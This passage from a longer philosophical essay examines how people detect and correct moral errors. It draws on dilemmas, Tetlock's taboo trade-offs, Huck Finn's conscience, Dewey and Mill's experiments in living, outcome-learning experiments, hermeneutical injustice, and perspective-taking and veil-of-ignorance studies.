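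Both sides allow Clara to go on believing that promises bind, and neither gives her a reason to revise her principles. They differ over when to stop looking for a mistake. Someone who thinks that a correct morality yields no dilemmas will treat every apparent dilemma as a sign of misjudgment, and may discard a sound value to remove the conflict. A follower of Williams may accept a conflict as tragic when a better principle would have resolved it.

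### Making a norm more specific

A person who decides that a conflict does call for a change can drop one of the two values or rank it below the other. In 1990 the philosopher Henry Richardson proposed a third response, specification, in which the person keeps the norm but adds clauses about when, how, by whom or towards whom it applies. Paulo (2016), in *Specifying Specification*, discusses this as a way to keep a stable connection between the foundations of an ethical theory and its application to particular cases.

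Suppose a doctor believes she must keep her patients' secrets and protect people from serious harm. A patient tells her that he is going to kill his former wife. If she dropped confidentiality, patients would stop confiding in her. If she ranked it below safety in every case, she would have to report each patient who admitted to driving too fast. She can instead make the first norm more specific, so that doctors must keep their patients' secrets unless a patient credibly threatens a particular person's life. This removes the conflict and leaves the norm unchanged for almost everyone she treats.

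Richardson judged a specification by how well it fits the person's other norms, so the method is a small-scale version of reflective equilibrium and shares some of its weaknesses. The doctor could also have added "unless keeping the secret would be inconvenient", and only her other convictions would count against that exception. Specification can also hide moral residue, because the new norm implies that she never owed the patient secrecy about this, even though he trusted her and may feel betrayed.

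The alternative is to leave the norms general and weigh them in each case. Beauchamp argues in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms* that people need judgment to resolve conflicts between principles. In his view, such judgments are not arbitrary as long as they stay within the demands of the principles, even when one principle overrides another. According to *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, Ross thought people need judgment both to decide which duties are relevant to a case and to settle conflicts between them.

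Which approach is better probably depends on how often the conflict will recur. Clara is unlikely to have to choose between a wedding and a fever again, so she doesn't need a rule for it. The doctor may well meet another patient like this one, and her patients and anyone they threaten have an interest in knowing beforehand what she will do.

### Trade-offs that people prefer not to see

Both approaches require a person to examine the conflict, which is sometimes hard to do. The American psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied sacred values, which a community considers too important to trade off against ordinary goods such as money. He calls an exchange of a sacred value for an ordinary one a taboo trade-off, and a choice between two sacred values a tragic trade-off.

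In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) asked 228 people to judge a hospital manager named Robert. In one version, Robert had to choose which of two dying boys, one of them called Johnny, would receive the only available liver. In the other, he could spend a million dollars on saving Johnny or on equipment and salaries. Some participants read that he found the decision easy and made it quickly, others that he made it only after long thought. The table gives their average moral outrage on a scale from 1 to 7.

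| Robert's choice | Decided quickly | Decided after long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny over the money | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| The money over Johnny | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Johnny over the other boy | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| The other boy over Johnny | 4.31 | 3.33 |

People thought better of Robert for taking his time when he had to choose which of two boys to save, but worse of him for taking his time when the choice was between a boy and money, even if he went on to save the boy. This is a problem for moral correction, because a person would need to think a conflict over to find out whether it hides an error.

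People also seem to feel tainted by their own thoughts. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked student activists how keen they were to campaign against a proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Mainstream liberals and conservatives were keener if they first had to consider a list of taboo trade-offs. The list did not make libertarians keener, as they saw little wrong with most of the trades.

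Refusing to compare two values may be justified. Someone who can name the price at which he would betray his friend is hardly a friend, so the refusal may be part of friendship. But hospitals have limited budgets, so somebody has to compare lives with money. Fiske and Tetlock, in *Taboo Trade-offs* (1997), describe how people avoid noticing that they make such comparisons. In private life, people keep different relationships apart and rely on routine to choose between them, so a lawyer seldom has to ask herself whether she prefers her husband or her career. Officials conceal their criteria or assure people that they would never put a price on life. If the trade-off becomes public anyway, they delay the decision or pass it to somebody else.

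Fiske and Tetlock illustrate the last two tactics with an earlier experiment by Tetlock and Richard Boettger. Participants played regulators deciding whether to admit a drug that would save 300, 600 or 900 people and, in some versions, kill 100 or 300 others through side effects. Those who would have to answer publicly for admitting a drug that killed some people were especially keen to postpone the decision for a year or refer it to another agency, even though the researchers had told them there was almost no chance of finding a safer drug in the meantime.

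Whether a trade-off seems taboo or tragic can also depend on how it is described. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as routine or tragic. Robert's million dollars could pay for equipment that saves other patients, so a spokesman could present the choice as one between lives rather than between money and a life. That description might be more accurate, or it might be an excuse for raising salaries. Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, argues that taboos on weapons can lose their hold on individuals in this way when they conflict with other norms. His example is the American general George Marshall, who proposed using chemical weapons in the Second World War.

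Outrage is therefore poor evidence about which trade-offs are wrong. One item on the activists' list was paying another man to serve in one's place after being drafted into the military. This was legal during the American Civil War, and wealthy men did it.

### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

In Mark Twain's novel *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck has learned a faulty morality. *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) examines the episode in which he is helping his friend Jim escape from slavery. As they approach the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience begins to trouble him because Jim belongs to Miss Watson, who never did Huck any harm. When Jim says he will steal his own children if he can't buy them, Huck is appalled on behalf of their owner. He decides to turn Jim in, and at once feels "light as a feather".

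As Huck paddles away to turn Jim in, Jim calls after him that Huck is the only friend he has. Huck feels sick. When two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, Huck tries to tell the truth but cannot, and says white.

Bennett points out that all of Huck's reasons favor giving Jim up. Huck thinks he would be returning property to a woman who has done nothing to deserve losing it. He has only a feeling against doing so, and he never turns it into a reason. It doesn't occur to him that he might owe Jim something as a friend, or that nobody can steal a person because nobody can own one. So he blames the feeling and concludes that he is too weak to do right. Since doing right is so much trouble, he gives up morality and resolves to do whatever comes handiest.

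Huck sees the conflict clearly but looks for the error in the wrong place. Moral residue, the regret that remains after a choice, would not have corrected him either. He reflects that he would feel just as bad if he had handed Jim over, as Williams would expect of someone in a real dilemma. The regret is the same whether both claims are sound or one of them is monstrous.

Heinrich Himmler, who directed the murder of Europe's Jews, is Bennett's example of someone who put his principles above his sympathy. He too saw sympathy as something to overcome, and he told his generals that their glory lay in having seen the corpses and remained decent men. The eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards could contemplate the eternal torment of sinners without pity, so he apparently felt no conflict. Feeling no conflict is no better evidence of sound principles than feeling conflict is of bad ones.

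Bennett recommends checking principles against sympathy, but he does not make sympathy a fixed standard. A mother whose sick child screams at the sight of the doctor should still hand the child over. He also thinks it was right to fight for the Allies in the Second World War, and that a soldier horrified by particular incidents should not have become a pacifist because of them. Huck did not see that a person can live by principles and still revise them.

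Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, argues that a careful reading of the novel, especially its final part, does not support the lessons Bennett draws from it. Twain described the episode as a collision between "a sound heart & a deformed conscience", which suggests he saw more moral insight in Huck's heart than Bennett allows. Bennett's point about locating errors still holds, because it requires only that somebody could be in the position he describes.

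### Telling a hard situation from an error

A person in Huck's position can usefully ask what would have to change for the conflict to disappear, and whether that change would be welcome. Clara's conflict would disappear if her brother's fever stayed away, which everybody would like. Huck's would disappear if he had never grown fond of Jim, if Jim had not wanted to be free, or if nobody could own Jim. The first two changes save the principle of ownership only by making somebody care less or want less, which is a reason to suspect the principle. But a person has to judge the changes by her present values, so Huck might simply have wished that Jim were content.

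Repetition is another sign. Clara's promises clashed because of a fever, whereas slavery set ownership against friendship wherever a free person and a slave became close. A conflict that keeps returning probably has a cause other than luck, but that cause need not be a false principle. Nurses on an overcrowded ward choose between patients every day, and they would be wrong to infer that some patients matter less. Marcus's advice implies that the ward needs more beds.

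It also helps to ask whether the person who loses out could accept the explanation. Clara's friend believes in keeping promises and in looking after brothers, so she can be hurt and still see why Clara stayed away. Huck could have told Jim's children only that a stranger owned them, which would have given them no reason to accept their fate. But people also reject good explanations when they have something to lose, as Miss Watson would have if told that she had never owned Jim.

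Finally, a person who finds a question too offensive to consider has learned nothing yet about whether her value is sound. Observers judge hesitation harshly, and Tetlock and Boettger's participants readily put off decisions they had to answer for. She may therefore think more honestly if she first considers the question in private, although nobody will be there to point out what she has overlooked.

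## Consequences as tests of moral principles

A person who thinks a conflict through in private can consider only the results she can imagine. Acting on her view may produce results she did not imagine, and these may change her mind. The American philosopher John Dewey thought people should deliberately use such results to test their moral views, much as scientists use experiments. But a result counts against a moral view only if somebody thinks the result is bad.

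### Dewey's cycle of valuation

Dewey distinguished between valuing something and evaluating it. A child who jumps up and down at the sight of ice cream values it. She evaluates it only when she asks whether she ought to want it, usually because wanting it has caused trouble. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, Dewey treated an answer to that question as a hypothesis that if a person acted in a certain way, certain consequences would follow, and the person would value them.

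Suppose a woman who eats ice cream out of habit keeps getting stomach aches and discovers that she cannot digest lactose. She could give up ice cream, take pills, or buy a lactose-free kind. She imagines each option, chooses the lactose-free ice cream, and then finds out whether she enjoys it as much as she expected. By the end she wants something different, so she has learned more than a new way to get the same thing.

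Dewey thought moral judgments could improve in the same way. As Eames (1961), in *The Cognitive and the Noncognitive in Dewey’s Theory of Valuation*, notes, he called his theory of valuation a "special case" of his general method of inquiry. The headmaster who canes pupils for lying might go through these stages:

1. **Habit.** He canes liars because his predecessors did.
2. **Problem.** The pupils he canes go on to lie more skilfully.
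3. **Proposed end.** He decides that he wants as few lies as possible, and plans to reward pupils who report liars.
4. **Action.** He tries this for a term.
5. **Outcome.** He hears fewer lies, but friends stop trusting one another, and he comes to dread reading the reports.
6. **Revised end.** He realizes that he wants pupils who can trust each other, so he stops rewarding informers and promises not to punish anyone who owns up.

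The new aim is also provisional. If pupils who trust each other start covering up for a bully, the headmaster will have to reconsider it.

At the third stage he chose an end without knowing what he would have to give up for it, which Dewey thought was a common mistake. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), Dewey used a comic tale by Charles Lamb about villagers who discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside. They like it so much that they keep burning down houses to get it. Dewey argued that if people could judge an end apart from the means, there would be nothing absurd about this. It is absurd because each time the villagers choose roast pork along with the loss of a house, and nobody who considered the two together would want them.

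However, an end that is harmful or dangerous to pursue may still be good. A refugee who turns back from a dangerous crossing has learned that she should not seek freedom by that route, but not that freedom is less valuable than she thought. The headmaster's case is different because he learned something about the end from the means. He had wanted a school without lies only because he assumed it would bring trust, and he found that such a school could also lack trust.

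Dewey concluded that people who demand unquestioning obedience to traditional moral precepts prevent anyone from learning whether there is a better way to live. He thought philosophers who try to prove what is good by argument alone make a related mistake, because an argument can at most make a value judgment plausible enough to be worth trying.

### Mill's breakdown and Owen's village

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill recommended trying out different ways of life, provided that nobody else was harmed. He wrote in *On Liberty* (1859), in a passage that Lee quotes in *Experiments in Living*, that "the worth of different modes of life should be proved practically". The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in 1991 that Mill's own early life was such an experiment.

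Mill's father brought him up on the principles of Jeremy Bentham, who held that pleasure is the only good and that one pleasure is better than another only if it is greater. At twenty, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he was working for came about at once. He realized he would not, and fell into a long depression. Nothing in Bentham's theory helped him out of it. He began to recover when he read things that moved him, and later found great comfort in Wordsworth's poetry.

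According to Schliesser (2024) in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, Anderson tests a theory of the good by whether it gives a person an understanding of herself that she finds compelling and that can explain both her crisis and her recovery. Bentham's theory failed this test for Mill because it gave him no reason to expect that a young man with his education and aims would find life empty, and it could not explain why poetry should help more than any other amusement. Mill came to think that some pleasures are better in kind than others, and Anderson reads this as a conclusion from experience.

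Mill's breakdown was a poor test of Bentham's theory. It involved one person and no comparison, and Mill's father had started him on Greek at the age of three, so exhaustion might explain the breakdown as well as his belief in the theory does. A follower of Bentham could also say that Mill simply had too little pleasure in his life until he found some in poetry. But the follower could say this after any recovery, whatever caused it, so no breakdown could ever count against the theory. Mill needed to know what was missing from his life, and he had not learned that from Bentham's theory.

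Experiments on whole communities involve more people, but they may also shape how those people judge the results. The mill owner Robert Owen described his Scottish factory village, New Lanark, as an experiment. He housed his workers better than other employers did and kept young children out of the mill so they could go to school. By all accounts he made a lot of money. Owen insisted that he was testing his principles, not his workers. But Schliesser points out that he also taught those principles to the villagers from a very early age. If the villagers then said they were content, an observer could not easily tell whether Owen's principles had made their lives good or whether the villagers had only been taught to approve of their lives.

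Ryan Muldoon, a philosopher who has extended Mill's idea to groups, wants many experiments side by side over a long time, among people with different values. He reads Mill as thinking that a way of life has firmer support when fewer people share the same idea of the good. Such diversity would help with Owen's problem, since villagers with different upbringings would not all judge New Lanark by what Owen had taught them. Nobody has to plan such an experiment, and Anderson has since treated the emancipation of slaves as one.

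### Discontent as a source of feedback

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, describes how people's values might improve through experience even when nobody is trying to test anything. He begins with Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched abroad and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. Railton defines a person's good as what a version of him with complete information and perfect reasoning would want him to want in his actual situation. That version of Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids.

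Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse. Later he sees a sign for 7-Up, buys some because he knows the name, and feels better by the next morning. After several such trips, he starts to want clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad. He never hears about dehydration, but what he wants has moved closer to what is good for him. This can happen because his body needs water whatever he believes, and he feels the effects of not meeting that need.

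Railton thinks something similar can happen in a society. He identifies what is morally right with what people would approve of if they had full and vivid information and counted the interests of everyone affected equally. When a society discounts a group's interests, the group's members suffer as a result and are likely to become discontented. They may then protest, refuse to cooperate, or find allies. This gives the rest of society a reason to make concessions, and over time its moral norms may come to give more weight to the group's interests.

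Critics reply that people rebel because they are hungry and angry, and that calling their treatment wrong adds nothing to the explanation. Railton's account of norms contains an answer. If a roof collapses under snow, a builder may explain that the rafters ought to have been two inches by eight, not two by six. An engineer could say the same thing without the word "ought", but the builder's explanation is still true and useful. Similarly, facts about wrongness can explain a revolt if they consist of facts about whose interests a society neglects.

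The comparison with building works only if everyone agrees on the aim. Builders want roofs to stay up, but a nobleman may not want a society that counts his tenants' interests equally with his own. He can accept every fact about why the tenants revolted and still conclude that their lord should have kept more soldiers. So discontent can push a society towards equal consideration of interests, but it cannot show that morality requires it. Railton makes equal consideration part of his definition of rightness.

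How much pressure a group can exert also depends on its power. Slaveholders resented the prospect of losing their slaves and could make far more trouble than the slaves could, and cattle cannot protest at all. Railton does not claim that the process is reliable even for individuals. He thinks people often go their whole lives without recognizing some of their most basic interests, and that a culture can teach its members to want things that are bad for them. The absence of unrest is therefore poor evidence that nobody's interests are suffering, even though unrest is fairly good evidence that somebody's are.

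### The circularity objection

The objection that troubles all these accounts is the one that Gibson and Alican raised in the debate over Quine. A thermometer shows the same reading to observers with different values, but the same silent classroom can look like a success to one headmaster and a failure to another. In full, the argument runs:

1. An outcome counts against a principle only if someone judges the outcome to be bad.
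2. She needs some value to judge it by.
3. If she uses the value she is testing, the test will come out in its favour.
4. If she uses another value, that one needs support too. To test it by its consequences, she would need a third value, and so on.
5. So she must go on for ever, go round in a circle, or stop at a value that she does not test. If she stops, she is using that value as a fixed standard.

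The British philosopher A. J. Ayer held that people can argue about moral questions "only if some system of values is presupposed". Railton replies that the same is true of science. When two theories fit the same data, a scientist can't choose between them by logic and observation alone, but also needs some view of what makes a theory good. Ethics is therefore not unusual in relying on values. But scientists mostly agree about what makes a theory good, so Railton's reply does little to help two people who disagree about whether a frightened school is a bad result.

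The third step is too strong. A headmaster who values obedience above everything may find that caning makes his pupils obey him less when he isn't watching. He then has a reason to stop caning, even though he judges it only by how much obedience it produces. Mill similarly lived by a philosophy of pleasure and was miserable. Such failures correct a person's view of how to pursue an end but usually don't change the end. Mill still believed that happiness was the ultimate good, but concluded that people are more likely to find it if they aim at something else.

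A better reply addresses the last two steps and builds on the earlier answer to Alican. We can judge a result by a value other than the one being tested, and later test that value too. The headmaster judged his informer scheme by trust because he was surer of trust than of the scheme. When the pupils later protect a bully, he can use their safety to judge how much trust is worth. Trust was therefore never a fixed standard, although he was not questioning it at the time. Pragmatists such as Philip Kitcher, who measure progress by the problems people solve, also need this reply, because people use their values to decide what counts as a problem.

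But values that are used to test each other can all be bad. Imagine a society of duellists who prize honour and courage. They judge honour by the courage it inspires and courage by the honour it defends. Both values pass, and young men go on killing each other over insults. Repeating these tests will not help, because using two values only makes the circle in step 5 larger.

Their own reactions may still disturb these people, though. A father whose son dies in a duel may believe that the boy died well and expect to feel proud, but find that he can't. He did not infer his grief from any principle, and it conflicts with all the principles he holds. Dewey's distinction explains this. An evaluation includes a prediction about how a person will respond to an outcome, but believing the prediction doesn't make it come true. Mill was still Bentham's disciple when his depression began, and he wanted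 to feel what the theory led him to expect, but couldn't.

This reply seems to me to answer the charge of circularity, at least in part. Responses such as grief can conflict with every principle a person holds, so what she learns from an outcome does not depend only on the values she brought to it. But the father can treat his grief as a weakness, as Himmler treated sympathy, and he would need some other conviction to conclude that the fault lies with duelling. Upbringing also shapes responses, so if a society trains fathers thoroughly enough, some may feel only pride. Consequences can give a person reason to suspect an error that none of her principles would have revealed, but she still has to decide what the error was.

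### An experiment with thirteen dilemmas

Psychologists have begun to study how people change after seeing the results of moral choices. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025) reports four online experiments with a total of 2,328 participants. Each participant faced 13 dilemmas, based on historical events, in which a moral rule favoured one option and a simple count of costs and benefits favoured the other. After each choice, the participant read what happened next.

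In one dilemma, a ferry is sinking and a man frozen by fear or cold is blocking the rope ladder to the deck. The participant can push him off, which will probably kill him, or leave him there while the people below drown. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a condition that determined what happened next.

| Condition | If the participant pushes the man | If the participant does not push him |
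|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit reasoning succeeds | He dies and the others escape | He stays frozen and everyone dies |
| Rules succeed | The ladder falls with him and everyone dies | He slips and dies, and the others escape |

Participants gradually moved towards whichever approach had been working. In the first experiment, the proportion choosing the cost-benefit option rose from 52% on the first dilemma to 68% on the last when that approach succeeded, and fell from 56% to 44% when following rules succeeded. Participants' ratings of how right the actions were changed less than their choices, and in the second experiment there was no significant effect on the ratings.

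Participants might have learned about each approach in general, or only whether it is better to act or to hold back. The researchers could tell these apart because the rule sometimes required action and sometimes forbade it. They compared several mathematical models of learning. In the one that generally did best when cost-benefit reasoning succeeded, a person estimates the chance that an approach will turn out well as

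(*a* + *g*) / (2*a* + *g* + *b*)

where *g* and *b* are the numbers of good and bad outcomes she has had with that approach, and *a* measures how firmly she began by expecting even chances. If *a* is 2 and cost-benefit reasoning has turned out well three times out of three, her estimate for it is 5/7, or about 71%. Her estimate for following rules, which she has not tried, is still 50%, so she becomes more likely to weigh costs and benefits next time.

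In the three experiments where the researchers fitted these models, the model in which people learn about approaches fit 86% to 93% of participants best when cost-benefit reasoning succeeded, but only 28% to 42% when following rules succeeded. When rules succeeded, most of the other participants seemed to learn about acting and holding back. Maier and colleagues suggest that the results differed because cost-benefit reasoning is a single method that applies everywhere, whereas the relevant rule changed from one dilemma to the next. For example, learning that not killing led to good outcomes did not teach a participant anything about buying stolen tax records.

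What participants learned also affected other decisions. In the second experiment, they each divided £200 between a charity that promotes infecting healthy volunteers to speed up vaccine research and one that supports conventional medical research. The researchers carried out the decision of one participant chosen at random. Those who had seen cost-benefit reasoning succeed gave the first charity £97.70 on average, and those who had seen rules succeed gave it £86.73. The difference was small and only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.047, one-sided).

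In the larger third experiment, the researchers detected no effect on donations across all participants, but did find one among those who had learned about approaches in general. In the fourth experiment, they tested only such learners and found the effect again, even though the participants donated about two hours later on average, in what looked like an unrelated study by other researchers. The participants were therefore probably not just trying to please the experimenters, but two hours is too short to show that anyone's morality had changed permanently.

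### Who decided which outcomes were good

The researchers wrote the outcomes and chose which approach would succeed. They asked 27 people in a pilot study to rate the outcomes, and rewrote those rated as fairly neutral. Participants in the main experiments also gave their own ratings, from −100 to 100, which the models of learning used. Maier and colleagues say that this "sidesteps" the question of how people determine whether an outcome is good or bad.

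So the experiments do not refute the circularity objection. In the formula, *g* and *b* count outcomes that the participant has already classed as good or bad, and nothing she learns changes how she classes them. In the ferry dilemma, for example, the man dies in all four versions, and only the fate of the other passengers differs. Participants had to value those lives before they could learn anything from the results. They could then learn only which approach tended to save them, which Gibson would have recognised as a test of means.

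The results still matter for moral correction, because many people do not regard moral rules as means to good outcomes. Someone may say that killing an innocent man is wrong whatever the consequences, yet become more willing to do it after reading that it turned out well. Maier and colleagues found some form of learning in at least 95% of participants, and infer that at most 5% of people would stick to moral rules even if the results had mostly been bad. That is a lot to infer from imaginary choices with no real consequences for the participants, but the finding suggests that some convictions people describe as unconditional depend on their experience of what happens when they act on them.

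The changes in participants' views were not necessarily improvements. The two groups moved in opposite directions because the researchers had invented opposite outcomes for them, so at least one group learned a lesson that is false of the real world. Yet 67% of participants in the fourth experiment said that the task was informative about the real world. Maier and colleagues compare learning from the task to learning from stories. Readers of *Robin Hood* see a man break the law for the greater good and succeed, but he succeeds because the author chose that outcome.

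People will learn even less plausible lessons if someone tells them they are right. In *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’*, participants received feedback on which choices were morally correct, according to rules the researchers had made up. They learned the rules within 30 trials and kept applying them after the feedback stopped. This feedback was closer to praise and blame than to experience of consequences. The difference matters because a teacher can mark any answer as correct, but it is harder to make people content with any way of life, though Owen may have managed it.

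### How people fail to learn from outcomes

In these experiments, participants saw the result of every choice immediately. Outside the experiments, a result may come too late for the person who could learn from it. If caning makes boys deceitful as adults, the headmaster who caned them may have retired before anyone could notice. Maier and colleagues suggest that when consequences are delayed, hidden or ambiguous, people may rely more on what others think of their decisions. A community can remember results longer than one person can, but it can also pass on a mistaken account of them.

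Lonnie could learn from the milk because he was the one who felt sick, but the harm may also fall on somebody else. Railton mentions a worker who becomes a manager and finds himself less willing to deal with employees' grievances than he had once wanted managers to be. His former workmates also confide in him less, so he hears less about the effects of his decisions even though they now affect his workmates more.

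Even people who hear about the bad effects of a decision may give them little attention. UC Irvine's *Learning How to Make Moral Decisions* (2026) summarises a talk on this problem by the psychologist Falk Lieder, one of the researchers behind the experiments with 13 dilemmas. According to the talk, people who attend to how their past actions affected distant others learn to give them more consideration, whereas people who attend mainly to effects on their own group become more tribal. A guided, structured reflection on the most important consequences of a past decision reduced this bias and made participants more willing to help strangers. If this is right, experience alone does not make people more impartial, because two people can learn equally well from the same decision and draw opposite lessons.

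Chance is a further source of error. If a man honestly tells a friend that her outfit is out of date, and a message on her phone upsets her before she can answer, he may conclude from her reaction that honesty hurts people. Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues give this example in *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*, where they tested how far people make such mistakes. In their experiment, 130 participants each made 125 decisions about a runaway wagon carrying explosives and dangerous pathogens. They could send it towards a reservoir, where it might cause a disease likely to kill about two people, or down a closed track, where it might kill a colleague. Either choice could also end with nobody hurt.

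In 30% of trials, a computer error sent the wagon the opposite way from the participant's choice, and the participant was told so. Suppose someone chooses the closed track, but the computer sends the wagon to the reservoir and nobody falls ill. She has learned something encouraging about the reservoir but nothing about the closed track. If she reasons carefully, she will be more inclined to choose the reservoir next time, but if she simply repeats whatever choice was followed by a good result, she will choose the closed track again.

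| What happened to the wagon | Repeated the choice after a good outcome | Repeated it after a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| It went where the participant sent it | 90.2% | 87.0% |
| An error sent it the other way | 88.6% | 88.7% |

Tahmasebi and colleagues conclude that people use both kinds of learning. The two seem to have cancelled out after the computer made an error. On average, participants neither repeated a choice because of a lucky result nor drew the right lesson from it. A symbol on the screen also showed them whenever the computer had made an error, an advantage that people seldom have.

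Without such a signal, a person needs many trials to tell a good principle from a lucky one. If one way of handling a confession turns out well 60% of the time and another 40%, someone who tries each once will see the better one succeed and the worse one fail only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). She will see the reverse 16% of the time and no difference the remaining 48%. Most people face any particular moral choice too rarely to do much better.

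Finally, people can explain an outcome away, as Owen did when he credited his principles with success and blamed other things for failures. New Lanark had belonged to his father-in-law, David Dale, who had also tried to improve his workers' lives. Schliesser notes that Owen called Dale's efforts a very partial experiment and criticised him for leaving much of the supervision to others. When Owen's own version succeeded, he declared his principles valid for all times, persons and circumstances. He later founded a community at New Harmony in Indiana, which fell apart within about two years, and he blamed the habits its members had brought from the old society.

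Owen's explanations might still have been correct. A sound principle can fail because people apply it badly, and anyone who dropped a principle after one bad result would soon have none left. But such explanations have consequences that people can check. If old habits ruined New Harmony, then a community of people who had grown up under Owen's system should have done better. Someone who blames old habits but never looks for such a community is protecting the principle from the test. People can more easily be honest about this if they decide which results would count against a principle before anyone knows the results.

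## What people left out of the discussion can reveal

Someone who decides in advance which results would count against a principle can list only the results she thinks of. Suppose every member of a town council drives to work. The councillors want to treat all residents fairly, and each winter they have the snowploughs clear the busiest roads first and the pavements last. They could examine this policy for years without finding a contradiction in it, and as drivers they would think it worked. They are most likely to learn what is wrong with it from someone who has had to push a pram along an uncleared pavement.

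### Missing facts, interests and concepts

The councillors don't know some of the facts, such as what the walk to the clinic is like in January and how many people fall on the way, and nobody in the room has a reason to raise them. A councillor who has read about the falls may still forget them when money is short, because cutting the pavement crew would harm nobody in the room. Reflective equilibrium will not help much here, since it adjusts beliefs people already have.

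A missing concept is harder to notice. In the mid-1970s, Carmita Wood quit her job of eight years in Cornell University's nuclear physics department because a professor kept making sexual advances to her. According to a memoir by Susan Brownmiller that Willis quotes, Wood didn't know what to say when a claims investigator asked why she had left. She cited personal reasons, and the state refused her unemployment benefits. After losing an appeal, she went to Lin Farley, a former colleague who belonged to a feminist discussion group. Every woman in the group had been through something similar. They decided to hold a public meeting about it, and when they needed a name for the subject, somebody suggested "sexual harassment".

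In 2007 the British philosopher Miranda Fricker made Wood's case her main example of hermeneutical injustice. People suffer it when they cannot make sense of an important experience, or explain it to others, because their group has had too little part in shaping shared concepts. Bartlett (2022), in *Children and Marginalization*, explains that these concepts leave out some of the victims' experiences because the victims are marginalized in the part of social life where those experiences occur.

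Such a gap distorts moral judgment as well as understanding. If asked, Wood's employers might have said, perhaps rightly, that a professor may flirt with a colleague. But they had no separate idea of a man who persists when a woman's job depends on putting up with him, so they had no occasion to ask whether that was wrong.

Another of Fricker's examples, also from Brownmiller, is a clearer case of correction. Wendy Sanford and her husband agreed that she was to blame for the misery she felt after having a baby. In the late 1960s she heard other women describe what we now call postnatal depression, and within forty-five minutes she realized that they had both been wrong and that her misery was not a personal failing.

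The philosopher Rebecca Mason objected in 2011 that people without power often understand their own experience well enough, and lack only an audience that understands it too. Wood knew that the professor was treating her badly. If the investigator was the only one who lacked the idea, the remedy could have been for him to listen longer. But no member of Wood's group knew how common the experience was until they talked to one another. People left out of a discussion may need to talk among themselves before they can tell anyone else what it is missing.

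### Imagining the other person's position

Kidder (2021) begins *The Role of Empathy in Moral Inquiry* with a passage from 1759 in which Adam Smith, the Scottish philosopher and economist, claims that someone who grew up alone could no more judge his own character than the beauty of his own face, because other people are the mirror in which we see our character. Smith knew that neighbours can be misinformed or partial, so he thought we should learn to imagine an impartial spectator who knows the facts, has no stake in the matter and enters into the feelings of everyone concerned.

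A councillor could ask whether such a spectator would approve of leaving the pavements until last. But if she has never heard about the falls, the spectator she imagines will not have heard about them either. Kidder adds that people empathize more readily with those close to them or in their own group, and may take this shared feeling as evidence that they were right. He thinks people can correct this bias with effort, by seeking unfamiliar experiences and by listening to those whose experiences they cannot have.

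In *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), Eyal, Steffel and Epley described tests of understanding other people to 336 respondents, and 68% predicted that participants would do better if they imagined themselves in the other person's position. But Eyal and colleagues found no consistent improvement in their experiments. Participants relied less on their own point of view, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate.

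The last of their 25 experiments compared imagining with asking. One member of each of 104 couples predicted the other's answers, on a seven-point scale, to 20 questions about their opinions. Some had first spent about five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. Others had spent that time asking their partner about all or half of the opinions, without using the scale. Random guessing would get about three answers right.

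| What the predictor did first | Correct answers (of 20) | Answers they believed correct |
|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy they liked | 4.90 | 12.60 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 3.95 | 13.48 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered questions | 6.35 | 13.53 |
| Asked about the even-numbered questions | 7.43 | 14.45 |
| Asked about all the questions | 8.60 | 14.80 |

The drop from 4.90 to 3.95 could be due to chance, but those who imagined did significantly worse than those given no instruction to do so on another measure, the average distance between prediction and answer. As expected, people predicted an opinion better after hearing it, but they could not tell how much asking had helped, since confidence barely differed between the groups. *Through a looking glass darkly*, a review of this research, likewise concludes that people seem largely unable to detect when they are using an effective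 method. So a councillor who has imagined the pedestrian's walk may feel as well informed as one who has talked to pedestrians.

Those who asked about half the questions improved only on that half. The questions were deliberately unrelated, so the result may understate how much one answer reveals about another, but it suggests that asking can miss whatever the questions leave out. Cornell could have sent Wood a questionnaire about her pay, hours and office and learned nothing about the professor, so she needed a chance to raise the subject herself.

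Epley writes in *Be Mindwise* that imagining the other side's view in a conflict can make matters worse. Eyal and colleagues cite negotiation experiments in which people who took their opponent's perspective overestimated how selfish the opponent would be.

### What the veil of ignorance adds

Rawls's original position requires a stricter kind of imagination, in which people choose without knowing who they are. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, turned this into a short exercise and tested it in seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants. One experiment used the footbridge case, in which a bystander can push a man to his death to stop a trolley from killing five others. Participants imagined having an equal chance of being any of those six people and said what they would want the bystander to do for purely selfish reasons.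 Each person has a five in six chance of living if the bystander pushes the man, and a one in six chance otherwise. When participants then judged the ordinary version of the case, they approved of pushing more often than people who had not done the exercise.

Huang and colleagues found similar effects in a medical dilemma, a real donation to charity and a question about self-driving cars. They also found that reasoning about odds was not enough to produce the change. In one experiment, 735 people considered a car that could save nine pedestrians by swerving into a wall, which would kill its passenger. People who imagined a nine in ten chance of being a pedestrian approved of swerving more than people who imagined the same chance of being the passenger.

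Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, argue that these findings support consequentialist ethics. That is too strong. If a person has an equal chance of being each of *n* people, and *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the benefits to each, her expected benefit is

(*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ) / *n*

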